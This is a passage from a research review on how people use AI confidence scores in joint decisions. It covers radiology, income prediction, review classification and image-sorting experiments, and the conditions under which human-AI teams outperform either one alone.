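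Underweighting alone would be fairly harmless. If *d* is 1 and a radiologist moves only part of the way towards the right probability, she changes a decision only when an ideal reader would change it too. She misses some improvements but makes no new mistakes. Ignoring the overlap is worse, because it can move her in the wrong direction.

Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, roughly the rate in the experiment. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, judges it harmless and puts the chance of the finding at 10%. The AI then shows 40%. Although 40% is below 50%, it is well above the usual 15%, so taken by itself it is evidence that the finding is present. With the estimated weights, she would move to about 17%. But if the AI was reacting to the same shadow, its score adds no new information, and she should have stayed at 10%. In the data, radiologists similarly raised their own estimates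 on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, whereas the model's ideal reader would have lowered them.

The paper also gives the change in error for three groups of cases, under each version of the model. Error here is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which averaged 0.22 across the experiment. Weighting the three groups by size gives these overall changes:

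| Reader | Change in error from seeing the AI |
|---|---|
| Ideal reader | −0.077 |
| Underweights the AI but allows for the overlap | −0.054 |
| Underweights the AI and ignores the overlap | +0.001 |
| Actual radiologists | +0.002 |

An ideal reader would have cut the error by about a third. Underweighting the AI accounts for roughly 30% of the missing improvement and ignoring the overlap for 70%. This split is approximate because the estimated weight on the AI differs between the two versions of the model. The ideal reader's improvement also includes a gain unrelated to the AI, from correcting the radiologists' overestimates. Radiologists gave an average probability of 23% to findings that were present about 15% of the time.

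Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in 2023, and these estimates come from the August 2026 revision. They registered the experiment in advance, but not the procedure for choosing between the models.

These improvements are over a radiologist working alone, and the possible gain over the AI alone is smaller and less certain. On the 73% of cases where the five specialists leaned clearly one way, the formula combining both judgements outranked 62% of the radiologists, and the AI alone outranked 61%. Much of what the radiologists could have added may therefore be in cases where the specialists were divided.

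Unlike the participants in the income experiment, radiologists working without help did better than the AI on cases where it was unsure. But seeing the AI's probability made them worse on those same cases. For airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the most accurate way to divide the work would involve radiologists in about half of the cases, and that they should not see the AI's output in most of those.

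The experiment shows that experts can fail to combine a score with useful knowledge of their own. It had no group that saw the AI's verdict without a probability, so it can't isolate the effect of showing the probability.

### Self-confidence moves towards the AI's

To override an AI well, a person also needs to judge reliably how likely she is to be right herself. *As Confidence Aligns* suggests that seeing an AI's confidence can disturb that judgment. In this experiment, 270 people predicted incomes in three stages of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People working alone were right on about 64%.

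In the middle stage, participants gave their answer and their confidence before they saw the AI's for that question, so the AI could influence these ratings only through earlier questions. The gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4% shrank by 0.42 standard deviations once people began working with the AI. When they worked alone again, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start, so about 70% of the change remained.

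Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and this weakened the effect:

| | Gap while working with the AI | Gap when alone again |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.53 smaller | 0.41 smaller |
| Feedback | 0.32 smaller | 0.18 smaller, not significant |

The effect did not detectably depend on whether the AI advised the person, worked as an equal partner or made the decision while the person watched.

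The shift was unhelpful for most people. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were less confident than the AI but already more confident than their accuracy justified, so moving towards the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. If the AI were acting as an adviser, people like this would be too ready to keep their own answers.

But a shift of this size probably does little harm. Among participants whom the AI advised, the gap had a standard deviation of about five points in the middle stage, so 0.42 standard deviations is roughly two percentage points. Suppose a person is 70% sure of one answer, the AI is 72% sure of the opposite, and both figures are calibrated and independent. The AI is then right about 52% of the time. If a two-point rise in her confidence led the person to override the AI in 100 such cases, she would make about five fewer correct decisions than if she had followed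 it.

A uniform rise in her confidence would also leave her surer on the same cases as before, so she could learn to require higher confidence before overriding. The damage would be greater if her confidence on each case moved towards the AI's score for that case. Her confidence would then partly repeat the score, and comparing the two would help her less in deciding when to override. This could happen when the score appears together with the case. The experiment didn't test this for first answers, but when people had an AI adviser, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 points for first answers to 3.0 for final ones.

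*As Confidence Aligns* offers two pieces of evidence that the shift matters for decisions, but neither is strong. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but this link was no longer significant later (0.06 and 0.03). With 270 people, a drop of that size could easily be chance. The correlation also compares different people, whereas knowing when to override the AI depends on whether a person is more confident on the cases she gets right. People with poorly calibrated confidence also made less accurate final decisions with an AI adviser (a correlation of −0.22). But in a group where most people are overconfident, the least accurate tend to have the worst calibration, so their weaker skill could explain both.

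The study had no group that saw the AI's predictions without its confidence, so some of the shift could reflect practice or having an AI partner. The researchers note that people who began more confident than the AI often became less confident, which general encouragement wouldn't explain. But extreme first measurements tend to be followed by more moderate ones, which could produce the same pattern.

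### How much does each failure explain?

Where the AI is clearly the better judge, a lack of useful information probably explains most of the missing gain, most clearly in the hotel reviews. The confidence-based rules tried by Xu et al. and Kong et al. also support this explanation. These rules are cruder than an ideal decision-maker and may have missed some information, but their results show little sign that a large gain was available.

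Misusing scores matters more where people know things that the AI doesn't, as the LSAT and radiology results suggest. But people don't always misuse them. In Li and Steyvers's coloured-dots experiment, people with a 66% accurate AI and the most informative score achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain over the AI, though conditions were favourable.

The estimates of underweighting and ignored overlap come from two findings on chest X-rays and one AI model. The evidence for the shift in self-confidence comes only from the income task, and that experiment doesn't show how much the shift reduces accuracy. Ignoring overlap could be a wider problem, since people and models often work from the same evidence, but the estimate that it accounts for 70% of the missing improvement applies only to the radiologists studied.

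## When has a team with a displayed score beaten both the person and the AI?

In several experiments, people who could see an AI's confidence score made more accurate decisions than either people or the AI alone. But most of these experiments had no group that saw only the AI's predictions, so we can't tell whether people would have done just as well without the score.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

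Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that teams would have room to improve on both. They noted that in earlier studies, including the 2020 income experiment, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, which left few mistakes for people to correct. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. In each task, about 100 people worked alone, and about 100 others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score next to the question.

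| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's prediction and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Book reviews | About 85% | 84% | About 87% |
| LSAT questions | About 67% | 65% | About 80% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates. Each is people's accuracy in a pilot plus the gain that Bansal and colleagues report relative to unaided people, which is 2.2% for books and 20.1% for the LSAT.

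A different set of reviews could have noticeably changed the lead in the beer study. Everyone judged the same 50 reviews, and the AI was wrong on only eight of them. To finish five points ahead of the AI, the average participant had to correct two or three more mistakes than they introduced. The result probably doesn't depend on who took part. Individual accuracy had a standard deviation of five points, so an average over 100 people should be accurate to within about one point.

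The score contained enough information to produce the whole gain. On the 25 beer reviews where the AI was less confident, it was right on 18 (72%). On the other 25 it was right on 24 (96%). Suppose that people alone were right on 82% of the reviews in each half. Someone who answered the first 25 herself and followed the AI on the rest would then have been right on

(82 + 96) / 2 = 89%

of the reviews, which is what the teams achieved.

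Participants may not have worked this way, though. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 descriptions of how people had used the AI, from groups with and without explanations. Only 90 mentioned its confidence, and in 24 of those, people described being more willing to accept its answer above a certain level of confidence. Others may have used the score without saying so. But participants may also have noticed when the AI called an obviously hostile review positive. They had a reason to look for such mistakes, because they could earn a bonus for accuracy above 90%, and they couldn't reach that by always accepting the AI's answer.

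A group that saw recommendations without scores would have helped separate these possibilities. Bansal and colleagues didn't include one, because they wanted to know whether explanations would improve on a display that already showed confidence.

The book reviews show that a similar score can help less on another task. The AI was again right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews and 24 of the others, and people alone were about as accurate as on the beer reviews, but they gained much less from the AI's help. The difference is presumably due to which reviews people got wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that the AI was seldom right on the book reviews people struggled with, so it could do little to help. They also write that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's on this task, but this is hard to reconcile with another passage, which reports that most people were right on most of the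 reviews the AI got wrong.

### Photographs near the ceiling

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, reports an even stronger result. People working with an AI were nearly as accurate as a perfect chooser, who is right whenever the person or the AI, working alone, would be right.

The 132 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each person classified 192 photographs with the AI's help and 64 without it, in alternating blocks, and learned the correct answer every time. As in the researchers' later experiment with the same kind of photographs, shades of green showed the AI's confidence, and each participant worked with an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

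People did better with any of the three AIs than alone, but the teams clearly beat the AI only when it was the weakest of the three. With the other two, the teams' accuracy was close to the AI's, and the paper reports no test of the difference. This resembles the meta-analysis's finding that teams usually beat both members when the person was the stronger one.

Nearly matching a perfect chooser is also less impressive here than on a yes-or-no question, because the display showed the AI's second and third choices as well as its first. A person who had mistaken a bear for a dog might recognise the bear on seeing "bear" faintly highlighted, even if the AI's first choice was "cat". The team would then be right where both the person and the AI alone would have been wrong, so it could reach the "ceiling" without always choosing correctly between their two answers.

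The comparison group in this experiment had no AI help, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence display. The clearest win came with the weakest AI, but in the later experiment, showing a weak AI's confidence did harm. People in the later experiment, unlike this one, gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Even so, people's own skill at recognising photographs is a likelier explanation for the win than the confidence score.

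### Better decisions, but not better than the AI

Two other studies did compare people with and without the score. Both found an improvement, but neither showed that a typical team beat the AI.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied what pilots do when ice forms on an aircraft in flight. A neural network served as a decision aid, helping them detect and respond to the ice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

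Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Since both groups knew something about the aid's reliability, the difference suggests that information about the current case was useful. But the abstract reports no result for pilots without the aid, or for following the aid every time, so this isn't evidence of complementarity. Unlike a worker sorting emails, the pilots could also see whether their response was working and change it before the approach was over.

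*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 445 participants predicted people's incomes, credit risks or students' results. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = .049).

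Most people still did no better than the AI, which was right on 76% to 88% of cases depending on the dataset. Only seven of the 148 people who saw its uncertainty beat it, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its predictions. If people had matched the AI on average, luck alone would have put far more of them ahead. The difference between seven and two could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 600 people each saw one of four displays of the AI's uncertainty. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups, and between 4.7% and 7.3% of each group beat the AI.

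Marusich and colleagues attribute their positive result to high-quality uncertainty information, which they checked against the true outcomes. They calculated a Brier score for each case and found that it was low when the AI was right and high when it was wrong. On a two-way question, this is nearly guaranteed. If the AI is right, it has given the true answer more than 50%, so the Brier score is below 0.25. If it is wrong, the Brier score is above 0.25. A confidence score that was badly calibrated, or that hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, would therefore also pass the check.

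### A gain of one profile in 40

A newer income experiment comes closer to showing a success caused by the score itself. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether Californians in a 2018 survey earned more than $80,000. Each person judged 10 practice profiles and 40 paid ones, with feedback after every decision. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles. The researchers randomly assigned participants with AI help to one of four displays, and recruited a fifth group without help in a separate batch.

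| What participants saw about the AI | Joint accuracy (or accuracy alone) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The group that saw the AI's confidence score beat both the AI and the people who worked alone, while the group that saw only its predictions didn't beat the AI. Consistent with this, the score group accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than the predictions-only group did when the AI's confidence was low. When its confidence was high, the score group accepted more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

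The evidence is still thin. Behzad and colleagues tested each group only against people without an AI, although the important comparison is with those who saw predictions alone. Their figures allow a rough test of that difference, which is 3.5 points with a standard error of about 1.7, right at the usual threshold for significance. The lead over the AI is 2.5 points, or one profile in 40, also about two standard errors.

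The researchers' choice of profiles also partly determined how useful the score could be. They chose paid profiles on which the AI made eight mistakes, four with confidence below 80% and four with confidence above it, so a participant who questioned only the low scores could catch at most half the mistakes. In everyday use, the share of mistakes with low scores might be higher or lower, and the gain might change with it.

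The display in the last row of the table gave a similar result without using the AI's own confidence. Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to predict where the AI would be wrong. They used it to group similar people, and showed participants how often the AI was right within each group. Participants who saw this figure were one point less accurate than those who saw confidence scores, a difference well within chance.

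### Using the score without showing it

Designers can also use a score to decide who should handle a case. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, sending the AI's low-confidence sentences to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did no better overall than unaided raters, and did worse when the verdict was wrong. Once raters had more practice, seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. The raters saw scores only for sentences on which the AI was fairly unsure, so the study doesn't test displaying scores across the full range. It does show that a score can be useful when people are better than the AI on the cases it flags, even if showing them the score doesn't help.

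### Four conditions for success

A team could more easily use a score to beat both the person and the AI if people were more accurate than the AI on its low-confidence cases, the score separated the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, people knew when they themselves were right, and the AI made enough mistakes that people could correct. The table compares three successes with displayed scores, one success with a rule, and three studies in which teams or rules gained little or nothing over the AI.

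| Study | People better where the AI is unsure? | Does the score discriminate? | Do people know when they are right? | Cases where people could correct the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: beer reviews | Probably (inferred) | Yes (measured) | Not measured | At most 16% |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues: photographs, weakest AI | Probably (inferred) | Not reported | Probably (inferred) | Many (measured) |
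| Behzad and colleagues: incomes | Not reported | Partly (set by design) | Not measured | At most 20% |
| Jain and colleagues: fact-checking by rule | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) | Not needed | At most 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues: incomes | No (measured) | Probably (inferred) | Not reported | At most 25% |
| Marusich and colleagues: three datasets | Not reported | Not established | Measured only after advice | At most 12% to 24% |
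| Xu and colleagues: mixed questions by rule | No (measured) | Weakly (measured) | Not reported | 8.9% (measured) |

The "at most" figures are the AI's error rates, since people can't correct more cases than the AI gets wrong.

The first condition most clearly separates success from failure, but researchers measured it mainly in studies without a successful display. For the beer reviews, the figures only suggest that people were more accurate than the AI on its low-confidence half. The AI was right on 72% of that half, and people were right on 82% of all the reviews. To lose their advantage, people would have had to be right on only 72% of the low-confidence half and 92% of the other half. A 20-point difference is possible, but in the fact-checking study people were only about 11 points less accurate on the flagged sentences than on the rest.

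This condition is easier to meet when people are about as accurate as the AI. In the beer, book, LSAT and newer income tasks, the two were within about two points of each other. In the 2020 income experiment the AI led by ten points, and Xu and colleagues' AI led by 19. Steyvers and colleagues' program for combining human and AI answers also needed the two to be similarly accurate. But equal accuracy isn't essential. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, people beat an AI that started about 13 points ahead of them, because its scores separated right predictions from wrong ones so well.

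That experiment is also the only one here that randomly varied one of the four conditions while keeping the AI's accuracy the same. The other comparisons are across studies with different people, tasks and AIs, so they can suggest which conditions matter but not how much. The card game varied how often people and the AI made the same mistakes, but it varied human-alignment at the same time.

The AI's confidence score for beer reviews was not as good as the best one in the dots experiment. Seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the lower half of its confidence scores. If each half is treated as a single score, the AUROC is about 0.72. This was apparently enough for the team to beat both the person and the AI when the two were equally skilled, provided that participants did use the score.

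Designers often aim for good calibration, but the list excludes it because people may be able to learn the right cut-off for a miscalibrated score. Nalisnick and colleagues cite user studies in which better-calibrated scores didn't improve people's decisions, including one where people tended to do better with scores that were too high or too low.

People don't need the third condition if they meet the first, because they can answer all the AI's low-confidence cases themselves. Otherwise they have to pick out the cases they can judge better than the AI.

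The photograph study suggests that people can sometimes tell when they are right. The photographs people felt unsure about were also hard for the AI, yet the teams were much more accurate than the AI on them. The researchers argue that people are experts at recognising everyday objects and have a good sense of when they have succeeded. However, participants rated their confidence after seeing the AI's advice, and disagreeing with it might have made them less sure. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how well people knew their own accuracy before they saw the advice.

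Meeting one condition can be useless if another fails. Among Xu and colleagues' questions, people's mistakes differed most from the AI's when looking for hidden agendas and sabotage. These are promising tasks for a team, but on the tests of deception the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers to check. On a set of short factual questions, the AI was right 98.3% of the time, which left so little to correct that Xu and colleagues excluded the set from their tests of combined judgement.

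Feedback may be a fifth condition. In the beer, photograph, dots and newer income experiments, people learned after every case whether they had been right. But none of these experiments compared people with and without feedback, and feedback clearly isn't enough by itself, because Marusich and colleagues' participants also got it after every decision and hardly any of them beat the AI.
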